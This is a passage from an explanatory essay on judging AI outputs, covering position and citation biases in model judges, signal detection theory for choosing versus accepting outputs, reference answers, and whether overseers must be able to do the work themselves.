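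The bias also changes with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4 points when Norman and colleagues tested it on answers to general questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and its preference depended on their order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in just one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such comparisons and leaned much less towards either position.

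The direction of a model's position bias can even reverse from one study to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge* but the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). A developer therefore cannot look up a model's position bias and correct for it. It is safer to run each comparison in both orders on the task at hand and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the judge has no real preference.

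Length seems to be less of a problem than it once was. In 2023, researchers worried that model judges rewarded long answers for being long. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. They used a single set of instructions, so judges given other instructions might still prefer longer answers.

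Citations can have a much larger effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) took 200 answers to questions that require combining several facts, and made a second version of each by adding source titles, citation markers and similar features. The content stayed the same and the judges could declare a tie, so every preference for the version with citations was a mistake. GPT-5.5 preferred that version 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.2 percent. Source names alone produced much of the effect, and added length did not explain it.

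The judges were much harder to fool when one answer was plainly wrong, choosing the correct answer at least 93 percent of the time, with or without citations. The risk of being fooled is greater when the candidates are close in quality, which is likely to be common in best-of-n because the same model writes them all.

### When a cue is good evidence

Features other than the final answer can also help a judge. A citation that supports its claim makes a report easier to check, and the user may have asked for one. A function that handles four parts of a refund policy will probably be longer than one that handles three. Such cues are useful when they lead the judge to examine the output more closely. For example, a judge needs to open a citation to find out whether the source supports the claim, because its presence shows only that the generator can write citations.

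Telling judges to disregard presentation can also keep them from picking the better answer, as Zhao and colleagues found with another set of pairs. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but the answer that included citations omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Human reviewers preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Under the strictest instructions, the model judges stopped rewarding citations but declared nearly every pair a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer only 2 percent of the time, and the other two judges did so 11 to 15 percent of the time.

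A two-step method worked far better. A model first rewrote both answers as plain records, keeping the reasoning and any gaps in it but removing the citation formatting. A judge then compared the records and picked the complete answer at least 97 percent of the time with each of the three models. This method cost five to six times as much as an ordinary comparison. The model also explicitly noted missing support when it rewrote the answers, so it may have already done part of the judging.

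When a judge compares candidates, the best evidence is often a disagreement between them. Suppose the shop's policy allowed returns only "within 30 days", without mentioning day 30. For a jacket returned on day 30, refund function B would refund nothing and C would refund $80. A judge who saw both would realise that someone has to decide what the policy means, but one who saw only B might overlook the line that compares the dates. A programmer writing the function from scratch might also miss the ambiguity by settling on one reading without noticing the other.

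Exam questions contain many such ambiguities, which the options usually resolve. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two widely used tests, they had to discard more than half of the questions because these were too vague or had more than one good answer. Seeing several candidate outputs can therefore help an overseer notice that the assignment needs correcting.

If a question has only one right answer and two candidates disagree, the judge knows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that either is right. Many of the programs that Ron and colleagues tested computed the same wrong circle, so a judge comparing two of them would have seen no disagreement.

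## Choosing the best candidate and deciding whether it is good enough

A judge who has found the better of two candidates still has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Psychologists have long studied a similar pair of tasks with faint sights and sounds. For example, they may ask a listener which of two intervals contained a tone, or whether a single interval contained one. Using signal detection theory, they can calculate from a person's performance on one task how well that person should do on the other.

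### Sensitivity and criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street to see whether a person is coming. The observer combines the sound of footsteps and the vague outline of a figure into one overall impression, which is usually stronger when someone is there. But the impression varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street sometimes gives a stronger impression than an occupied one.

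A judge of AI outputs is in a similar position. Suppose every output is either good or bad, and the judge forms an impression of each one's quality. Good outputs seem better on average, and the impressions of each kind follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. The judge's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the judge cannot tell good outputs from bad ones.

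To accept or reject a single output, the judge also needs a criterion, the lowest perceived quality they will accept. A strict judge and a lenient one may have the same sensitivity and still disagree about many outputs. The strict judge will catch more faults, even though they are no better at telling faulty work from sound work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate an example in which equally skilled reviewers catch 21.5 percent of errors if they wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work, and 50.6 percent if they wrongly reject 20 percent.

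It therefore takes two rates to measure a judge's sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, uses the standard formula, which for a judge of outputs becomes:

d′ = z(share of bad outputs rejected) − z(share of good outputs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations. A judge who rejects 90 percent of bad outputs still has a d′ of 0 if they also reject 90 percent of good ones.

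### The same judge at both tasks

Take a judge with a d′ of 1.5, so that bad outputs average 0 on the judge's scale of perceived quality and good ones average 1.5. When the judge compares one good output with one bad one, they choose correctly if the good one happens to look better. The difference between the two impressions averages 1.5, but it varies more than either impression does alone. If the two vary independently, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

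Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.06) = 0.86

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of course notes, uses the same √2 to work back from choices to d′.

Now the judge sees one output and has to accept or reject it. An unbiased criterion lies midway between the averages, at 0.75. A good output exceeds it with probability Φ(d′/2), or Φ(0.75), and a bad one falls below it with the same probability, so the judge is right 77 percent of the time.

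So a person who is equally able to judge quality in both tasks picks the good output from a pair 86 percent of the time and classifies single outputs correctly 77 percent of the time. Picking is easier because the judge has impressions of two outputs and knows that exactly one is good.

An overseer will often want to catch more than 77 percent of bad outputs. This judge can do that only by raising the criterion, which would also make it reject more good outputs.

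| Criterion | Bad outputs rejected (%) | Good outputs rejected (%) | Correct choices between a good and a bad output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.75 | 77 | 23 | 86 |
| 1.28 | 90 | 41 | 86 |
| 1.64 | 95 | 56 | 86 |
| 2.33 | 99 | 80 | 86 |

A judge that picks correctly 86 percent of the time must reject about 56 percent of the good outputs to catch 95 percent of the bad ones. Catching 95 percent while rejecting only 5 percent of the good outputs would take a d′ of about 3.3, and a judge that sensitive would pick correctly 99 percent of the time. The increase from 86 to 99 percent may look small, but it would cut the share of good work an overseer sends back from more than half to a twentieth.

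### Why choosing needs no criterion

The last column of the table is the same in every row because the judge never uses the criterion when choosing. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains that someone comparing two stimuli can choose the one that produces the stronger response, so they do not need to compare either response with a fixed criterion.

A judge can therefore become far too generous without getting worse at choosing. Suppose every output starts to look one standard deviation better to the judge, whose criterion stays at 0.75. Both outputs in a pair gain the same amount, so the judge still picks correctly 86 percent of the time, but now accepts 60 percent of bad outputs instead of 23 percent.

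In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed a large shift of this kind in AI judges, though towards strictness. They told five models to act as quality-control reviewers and accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the judges could always see the customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking.

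When the assistant gave no account, the judges wrongly rejected 39 percent of the correct recommendations. With a detailed account, they rejected 60 percent. They caught at least 99 percent of the errors either way, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. By the formula for choices, judges at these sensitivities would pick the better of two recommendations 96 percent of the time without an account and 97 percent with one, so a test of their picks would have shown almost none of the increase in wrong rejections. The d′ figures are rough because detection was nearly perfect.

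Part of the problem was that the judges could not tell which restaurant each review described. When the assistant gave its most elaborate account, labelling the reviews cut wrongful rejections by the worst-affected model from 96 to 65 percent. Two Anthropic models changed little under any condition, so a criterion that is stable in one judge may not be stable in another.

### Where the criterion should go

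Landy shows that the best criterion depends on how common bad outputs are and how much each kind of mistake costs. With bad outputs averaging 0, as before, it is

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(ratio of bad to good outputs × cost ratio)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the cost ratio is the cost of accepting a bad output divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. If half of all outputs are bad, the judge with a d′ of 1.5 should aim to catch 95 percent of them when accepting a bad output costs about four times as much as rejecting a good one. If only one output in ten is bad, the same criterion makes sense only when it costs about 34 times as much.

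Baggage screeners have a hard time deciding how suspicious a bag must be before they search it, because a missed bomb is a catastrophe but hardly any bags contain one. According to Landy, people are poor at choosing such a criterion when one possibility is much rarer than the other. An overseer whose AI model is usually right has the same problem. Practice at picking the best output is unlikely to help, because someone who only picks never has to weigh how bad a mistake would be against how rare it is.

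### What the calculation assumes

The figures of 86 and 77 percent depend on several assumptions, some of which often fail. For example, impressions of good and bad outputs may differ in spread. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that people's internal signals often vary more when there is something to detect than when there is not. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, treated the probability that a model gave to an answer as its impression, and similarly found that impressions of correct answers varied more than those of wrong ones in three small language models.

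The trade-off between catching bad outputs and keeping good ones depends heavily on how much each group varies. Suppose a judge picks correctly 86 percent of the time, but bad outputs vary one and a half times as much as good ones. Catching 95 percent of the bad outputs then means rejecting 71 percent of the good ones. If the good outputs vary one and a half times as much instead, it means rejecting only 43 percent. The record of picks is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which case applies.

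The calculation also assumes that an output looks equally good alone and beside another. Cueing breaks this assumption, since refund function D looks worse next to version E than alone. There is some evidence of a similar gap in language models. One of Cacioli's models had a sensitivity of 3.31 when it chose among four options, but only 1.39 when Cacioli measured sensitivity from the probabilities of single answers. The two tests used different wrong answers and different kinds of measurement, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from choosing.

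A further assumption is that quality lies on a single scale. The refund judge shows how this can fail, being very sensitive to mistakes about discounts but unable to detect mistakes about earlier refunds. The judge's d′ may be high when averaged over all faults, but it is 0 for the refund mistakes. Being stricter does not help, because the judge could catch 95 percent of those mistakes only by rejecting 95 percent of everything.

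### When every candidate is bad

The formula for choices covers only pairs that contain one good output, but a real set of candidates may contain none. If a generator gets each candidate right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the probability that four candidates are all wrong is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. The generator's coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is right, is the other 76 percent. Even a judge who always identifies the best candidate will therefore choose a faulty output 24 percent of the time if they have to pick one.

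Candidates from one generator are rarely independent, because some assignments are harder for it than others. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.5 on half of its assignments and 0.1 on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.3, but all four candidates are now wrong 36 percent of the time. If the candidates always succeeded or failed together, all four would be wrong 70 percent of the time.

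Bad outputs are harder to screen out when the judge picks the best candidate first and then decides whether it is good enough. The judge with a d′ of 1.5 and an unbiased criterion accepts 23 percent of bad outputs seen singly, but accepts the best of four bad outputs 64 percent of the time, because the winner is the one that happened to make the best impression. Even with a criterion strict enough to reject 95 percent of bad outputs seen singly, the judge would accept the winner from 19 percent of these sets. Reducing that to 5 percent would require a criterion so strict that the judge would reject 77 percent of good outputs seen singly.

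Giving the winner to a second judge who has not seen the other candidates would help. If that judge is equally sensitive and forms an independent impression, they will accept the bad winner only 23 percent of the time. But AI judges may not be independent enough for this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined one judge model's errors on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Three other models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.5 percent expected if their errors were independent.

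Police line-ups have the same weakness. A witness looks at a suspect among several people whom the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, any pick is wrong. When psychologists stage a crime and show some of the witnesses a line-up without the culprit, many of them pick somebody anyway, apparently the person who looks most like the culprit. Police therefore often tell witnesses that the culprit may not be present. This warning reduces mistaken identifications but does not improve witnesses' memory of the face, so it probably works mainly by raising their criterion for picking someone.

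### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six AI models answered those 68 questions in both the original and the altered form.

All six models did worse on the altered questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 93 to 84 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81 to 43 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better, but the drop varied widely even among models with similar scores on the original questions.

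Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models relied on familiar patterns in the answers rather than on reasoning. That is plausible, but a low criterion for accepting an answer could produce the same result. A model might accept one of the remaining options because it seemed fairly convincing, without firmly ruling out any of them. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the original questions had no "none" option, so we don't know how often the models would have chosen "none" when a listed answer was right. A model that always chose "none" would have scored 100 percent on the altered questions. A fairer test would include the option in every question and make it correct in only some of them.

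### The case for comparing

One could reply that people are better at comparing things than at judging them against an absolute standard, so comparison is the better foundation for oversight. Some schools assess essays this way. In comparative judgement, a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, teachers repeatedly decide which of two essays is better, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a scale. A harsh marker and a generous one may never agree on what deserves 7 out of 10, but they can easily agree on which essay is better. Each essay also appears in many comparisons, made by several teachers, which averages out individual mistakes.

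A large test on an AI judge supports this reply. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge about 7,000 pairs of answers to users' questions, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8 percent of pairs, but the direct comparisons tied on only 3.9 percent. If a tie counts as a coin flip, the separate scores agreed with the reference labels 60.5 percent of the time and the direct comparisons 80.6 percent. When the scores tied but the labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5 percent of the time. So the judge could detect many differences that did not show up in its scores.

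AI judges also tend to be too generous when they score each response on its own. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two of the judge models gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to responses that had lost a comparison. A company with a pass mark of 7 would have accepted many of these responses.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models judge whether passages of text answered a search query. Judging one passage at a time, the models were too generous on 19 to 45 percent of passages and too harsh on only 2 to 11 percent. The same models also picked the better of two passages, with each pair shown in both orders. They changed their pick when the order changed on 24 to 45 percent of pairs. On the remaining pairs, they were right 85 to 93 percent of the time. If the inconsistent pairs are counted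 as right half the time, the models' overall accuracy at choosing falls to between 72 and 77 percent.

Direct comparison has its own weakness, which Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* using four open models as judges. The researchers took the answer that a judge had liked less and rewrote it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. This reversed about 35 percent of the judges' direct comparisons but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by separate scores. When both answers followed every formatting instruction, the judges gave them equal scores 85 to 93 percent of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons.

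These results are more compatible than they seem, because a coarse score hides small differences whether or not they matter. Comparing candidates helped in Landesberg's test, where the hidden differences often mattered, and did harm in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, where they were matters of style. Comparison is probably the better method when the candidates differ in substance and the judge knows what to look for.

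But even a perfectly reliable comparison doesn't show an overseer whether the best output is good enough. A school that has ranked 200 essays still has to decide which ones pass, and it could have ranked them just as reliably if all 200 deserved to fail.

### Putting the threshold back

Comparisons can be used to reach an absolute verdict. For example, a school can mix in a few essays that examiners have already placed exactly at the pass mark, and pass any essay judged better than those. A company could do the same with AI outputs.

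Signal detection theory can estimate how much this helps. The judge described earlier, who has a d′ of 1.5 and has become one standard deviation too generous, catches only 40 percent of bad outputs. If this judge instead compares each output with one borderline example, the generosity cancels out, and they catch 70 percent of bad outputs while rejecting 30 percent of good ones. This is slightly below the 77 percent they would catch with an unbiased criterion, because their impression of the example is itself uncertain. If they average their impressions of nine borderline examples, the figure rises to 76 percent.

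Another approach is to have the judge verify each option separately, without seeing the others. Chandak and colleagues tried this on hard mathematics problems with the same small model whose picks had matched its written answers so poorly. The model had to label each option correct or incorrect, and it succeeded on a problem only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the wrong ones. This lowered its score to about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent it achieved when writing its own answers. Problem-by-problem agreement with those answers rose from 0.26 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. The overall scores were therefore similar, but the problems the model verified successfully were often not the ones it answered correctly.

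Giving the judge a reference answer made a much larger difference. When DeepSeek V3 judged the correctness of written solutions unaided, its agreement with the true result was 0.72 on the same scale. When it only had to decide whether a solution matched the known correct answer, agreement was 0.98. In further tests on science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80 percent of the errors that strong judges made without a reference answer were acceptances of wrong answers. That share is partly due to how many wrong answers there were to accept, but accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous kind of error for an overseer.

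Overseers seldom have a complete reference answer, since someone who already had the right function would not need an AI model to write it, but they can often get part of one. The shop could pick 50 past orders at random, have an employee work out the correct refund for each from the written policy, and reject any function that gets one wrong. If one order in ten involves an earlier partial refund, the sample will almost certainly include such a case, even if nobody thought to look for it.

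## Whether a judge must be able to do the work

The employee who works out 50 refunds by hand may never have written a program. An employee like that could not have written any of the four refund functions, but can show that D is faulty, which the judge who ranked all four correctly did not notice. So people can check at least some work that they could not do themselves.

Still, many people would want an overseer to have done the job themselves. Comparing 50 payments shows only whether D paid the right amounts on those orders. Even if it did, D could slow down the shop's website or expose customers' card details, and someone who has never built such a system may not know to check for these problems.

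### What the finished work reveals

*Can You Judge without Doing?*, the working paper from the business school INSEAD that contrasted coding students with film critics, sets out when judges need experience of producing the kind of work they judge. It distinguishes two regimes. In Regime 1, the observable features of the finished work fully determine its quality. In Regime 2, quality also depends on how someone produced the work, which judges cannot see in the finished work. In either regime, whether judges need experience also depends on whether they can get the necessary information second-hand or only by producing work themselves.

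Critics mostly work in Regime 1. If a good wine is one that tastes good, a critic can learn to judge wine by tasting a lot of it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this skill technical connoisseurship. According to the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), it rests on experience of the conventions of judgement, not of the skill being judged. But wine also has a Regime 2 side, because a critic who wants to know whether the grower used pesticides has to look at the vineyard's records.

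Critics are also a rather favourable example, because their opinions help set the standard they apply. If enough respected critics admire a film, their admiration is part of what makes it good. A code reviewer's opinion has no effect on whether code is correct, so a reviewer who admires refund function D is wrong.

Code review falls under both regimes. D's code determines what it pays on any given order, so a reviewer can in principle work that out by reading it. But a reviewer cannot tell from the code whether the generator tested it, or whether the generator copied a passage from a program whose licence forbids copying.

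In research, much more of the quality is hidden. A paper with one striking result looks the same whether the researchers ran a single experiment or ran twenty and reported the one that worked. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that papers leave out most intermediate reasoning and failed attempts. In their blind study of 26 pairs of research ideas, each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten pairs. Picking at random would have done so in about 13, so the text seems to have helped the judge little in telling them apart. An untested idea is not necessarily worse, though, and 26 pairs is a small sample.

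In the INSEAD framework, the remedy for judges who no longer produce work depends on the regime. In Regime 1 they can train on simulated cases, and in Regime 2 they can ask for documentation of the process. Where neither is feasible, the working paper recommends that they produce a modest amount of work to keep their judgement calibrated. These are predictions from a theory, and the evidence on whether producers make better judges comes from other sources.

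### Evidence from programmers, circuses and professors

Programming teachers can measure students' ability to read code separately from their ability to write it. In 2008, Lopez and colleagues tested 38 students at the end of a first Java course. Two reading skills, following a loop step by step and explaining in plain English what a piece of code does, together accounted for 46 percent of the variation in writing scores. Lopez and colleagues proposed a hierarchy in which these reading skills come before writing. If they were right, some people should be able to understand code they could not have written, which would be encouraging for oversight.

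The hierarchy has not held up well. In *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version on more than 600 students in an introductory Python course. For each of four exams, they compared 458 ways four skills might depend on one another. The original hierarchy was not among the best, although similar ones were, and the set of best candidates differed for each exam. The skills were related, but Fowler and colleagues concluded that scores from a single point in time can't show which skill students should learn first.

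One earlier study they review identified a more basic problem, that nobody can reliably make a reading question exactly as hard as a writing question. Explaining code is also only part of reviewing it. A student could explain what refund function D does and still not notice that it ignores earlier refunds.

A study of circus acts found a clearer advantage for producers. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to videos of new acts, and compared their predictions with the responses of 13,248 members of the public. Performers who created acts were better than managers at predicting the success of other people's novel acts, but not of their own, which they tended to overrate. The managers, whose job includes choosing acts, did no better than people with no circus background, according to Government Executive's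 *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016).

Lee (2016) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that most of these managers had once been performers. So past experience creating acts was not enough to make them good judges. Managers who were still creating acts were better judges than those who only managed.

Berg then tested the idea in a laboratory, randomly assigning people either to invent new products or to write criteria for evaluating them. Everyone ranked the same four product ideas, and the inventors were more likely to put the best one first. The exercise can hardly have taught the inventors much about the market, so it probably changed how they approached the ideas. Berg's explanation is that inventing makes people look for unusual ways an idea might succeed, while criteria tend to come from past successes. But the best of the four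 ideas was also highly novel, which favoured people thinking that way. The experiment doesn't show that inventing would help people find a fault in an ordinary piece of work.

The best evidence that people who do good work also judge it well comes from Italian universities. Academics there need a national qualification to become associate or full professors, and a committee of five professors in their field decides who gets it. The system draws the members at random from a pool of volunteers. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, used this lottery to compare committees whose members had stronger or weaker publication records.

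Replacing an average member with one whose record was one standard deviation stronger lowered candidates' chances of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 37 percent, so the stronger researchers set a stricter criterion. The accepted candidates also went on to receive more citations and the rejected ones fewer, which shows that the stronger researchers were more sensitive to quality as well. A stricter criterion alone would have raised the average quality of both groups, because it would have moved the weakest accepted candidates into the rejected group, where they would have been among the strongest.

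The effects were modest. Candidates who qualified as associate professors under the stronger committees were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, compared with a baseline of 17 percent. It is also unclear how much of this comes from doing research. The lottery decided which candidates the stronger researchers judged, but not who had a strong research record, and people with strong records may also be more intelligent or diligent. Everyone on the committees was a full professor, so the study compares more successful researchers with less successful ones. Someone who understood the field but had never done research might have judged about as well.

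Some of the benefit seems to have passed between colleagues. Evaluators who happened to serve with better-published colleagues adopted similar standards and wrote slightly longer and more complex reports. Judging also took time away from committee members' own work. They lost the equivalent of about 20 percent of a typical year's publications, so an organisation that uses its best producers as overseers will get less output from them.

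### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 could divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn until one divides it evenly, which happens on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking that 89 × 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication, which a child can do without knowing what a prime number is.

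This works because the standard is exact and the answer contains everything needed to check it, which isn't true of many assignments. To check that a summary of a 300-page document leaves out nothing important, a judge has to know what is in the document, and reading it is a large part of the work of summarising it. That may be one reason the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested detected additions to clinical notes much better than omissions.

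Showing that work is faulty can also be much easier than showing that it is sound. One order with an earlier partial refund proves D faulty, and once someone has found one, almost anyone can confirm the error. To accept a function, a judge needs some reason to believe that no such order exists. A judge who can't write the function may therefore be much better at confirming a fault that someone else points out than at looking for faults unaided.

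Mathematicians can sometimes leave all the checking to a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

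A proof checker needs no mathematical ideas, because it only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They used several checkers, written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to affect the verdict. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that, given the axioms of set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

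People can now be certain that the proof is correct without being able to follow it, let alone produce it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks, which the proof passed, and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims whose proofs existed only in Lean.

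### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can establish that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, the Riemann hypothesis states that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, except for the negative even numbers. Someone translating this into Lean might accidentally restrict the statement to inputs whose real part is 1/2. The statement would then be trivially true, and a checker would accept a very short proof of it.

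According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, it is very easy to write a complicated statement, call it the Riemann hypothesis and prove something else. An author can even redefine basic operations so that a familiar-looking formula loses its usual meaning. MIT lecture notes (2026) call this specification risk and leave it to humans to manage.

In this case, people had done that work in advance. In July 2025, more than a year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the library's statement, and after the proof came out, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. The experts needed only to understand what the hypothesis means and how Lean expresses it,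 which is a much more common kind of expertise than knowing how to prove it.

Specifying what a piece of software should do is usually harder than stating a mathematical conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis fits into a sentence, and mathematicians agree on its meaning, while a company's requirements may be spread over several documents and some employees' memories. If the refund judge wrote a formal specification covering discounts, dates and item counts but forgot earlier refunds, a proof checker could correctly certify that D satisfies it, and the shop would still overpay its customers.

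### Do AI judges need to know the answer?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 11 AI models to answer questions and, separately, to judge other models' answers to the same questions. They sampled 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, which included mathematics, multi-subject exam questions and writing. Three weaker models supplied the answers to be judged. Each judge saw one answer at a time and decided whether it was correct, so this was a test of verification.

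The judges did much better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine two rates: the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right, and the share of correct answers that the judge recognised.

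A judge that understood nothing could get the same scores, so they are not strong evidence that a judge needs to be able to do the work. For example, a judge could call every answer correct. On 100 easy questions, the weaker model gets 80 right. The judge recognises all 80, and 80 percent of the answers it calls correct are correct, which gives an F1 score of 89. On 100 hard questions, the weaker model gets only 20 right, and the judge's F1 score falls to 33. If the judge can answer the easy questions but not the hard ones, it will seem to judge far better where it knows the answer, although it gave the same verdict every time.

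The actual judges also tended to call too many answers correct. On MMLU-Pro, the share they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The correctness of the answer being judged is therefore a confound, because it can make a judge's ability to answer a question look more closely related to its accuracy as a judge than it is. When the judge can answer a question, the weaker model's answer is also more likely to be right, and these judges do well on right answers.

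Lin and colleagues removed the confound by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related when a third stays fixed. Let G record whether the judge answered a question correctly, J whether it judged the other model's answer correctly, and A whether that answer was correct. If r stands for the ordinary correlation between two of these, then

partial correlation = (r<sub>GJ</sub> − r<sub>GA</sub> × r<sub>JA</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>GA</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>JA</sub>²))

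Suppose answering and judging correlate at 0.45, and the correctness of the other model's answer correlates at 0.4 with answering and 0.6 with judging. Controlling for that correctness reduces the correlation between answering and judging to 0.29.

In the paper's main results, which cover 11 judges on three tests, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

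That conclusion seems too strong. Each variable they correlated is a yes or no, and the correlation between two such variables can't be high when yes is much more common for one than for the other. If a judge answers 60 percent of questions correctly and judges 90 percent of answers correctly, the ordinary correlation can't exceed 0.41, even if all its misjudgements fall on questions it got wrong. A partial correlation also combines cases where the answer being judged is right with cases where it is wrong. A judge inclined to approve will accept a right answer whether or not it knows the subject, so its knowledge can make a difference mainly when the answer is wrong.

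The figures for wrong answers are more worrying. On MMLU-Pro, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60 percent when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better, but the result shows that a judge that can do the work may still approve wrong answers.

Skill at answering and skill at judging are more closely related when whole models are compared than when single questions are. Lin and colleagues found that models which answered more questions correctly were generally better judges too. They also cite a strong correlation between answering and judging on JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges that Tan and colleagues published in 2025. In the exam research, total scores were also closely related, while agreement on individual questions was much looser.

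JudgeBench has judges compare two responses, only one of which is correct. A judge that can solve the problem can pick the response that matches its own solution, as Hift's competent student does on a multiple-choice test. Lin and colleagues tested single answers partly to avoid making judging multiple choice. A company choosing an AI judge could reasonably start with the models that are best at the work, but it should not assume that they will catch any given mistake.

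### Giving the judge an answer

Lin and colleagues also tried to make the judges use their own knowledge. They had each judge answer the question first, then gave it that answer as a reference when it judged the other model's work. Partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5.

A higher correlation between answering and judging doesn't in itself mean better judging. Having a judge compare everything with its own answer ties the two together almost by design, because the judge will be right when its answer is right and will tend to reject correct work when its answer is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, this method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly themselves.

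Human judges can use the same method, with the same risk. A judge who wrote a refund function before looking at the candidates might account for earlier refunds and immediately notice that D doesn't. But a judge whose own function had the same gap as D would be reassured that the two agreed.

A reference answer from a reliable source avoids this problem and can make up for a very large difference in ability. Chandak and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97 with the true results when it matched mathematics solutions to the correct answers. DeepSeek V3, which is about 400 times larger, reached only 0.72 without a reference. *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper by Krumdick and colleagues, reports a similar result in business and finance, where small models with a reference answer graded better than larger ones without one.

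The human graders in the same research also relied on reference answers. According to Chandak and colleagues, the questions covered so many specialised subjects that a person could grade the responses only by comparing them with the known answers. The graders competently graded responses to questions that many of them could not have answered themselves.

But whoever writes the reference still needs expertise. A reference also works best when a question has a single right answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only such questions, and they advise against simple matching for code, summaries, translations and proofs, where good outputs can differ widely. For some tasks, comparing the output with a reference is harder than checking it directly. If the assignment is to draw a network that contains a loop, a judge can just look for a loop, but working out whether the drawing has the same structure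 as a reference network may take much longer.

### Faults that a model cannot repair

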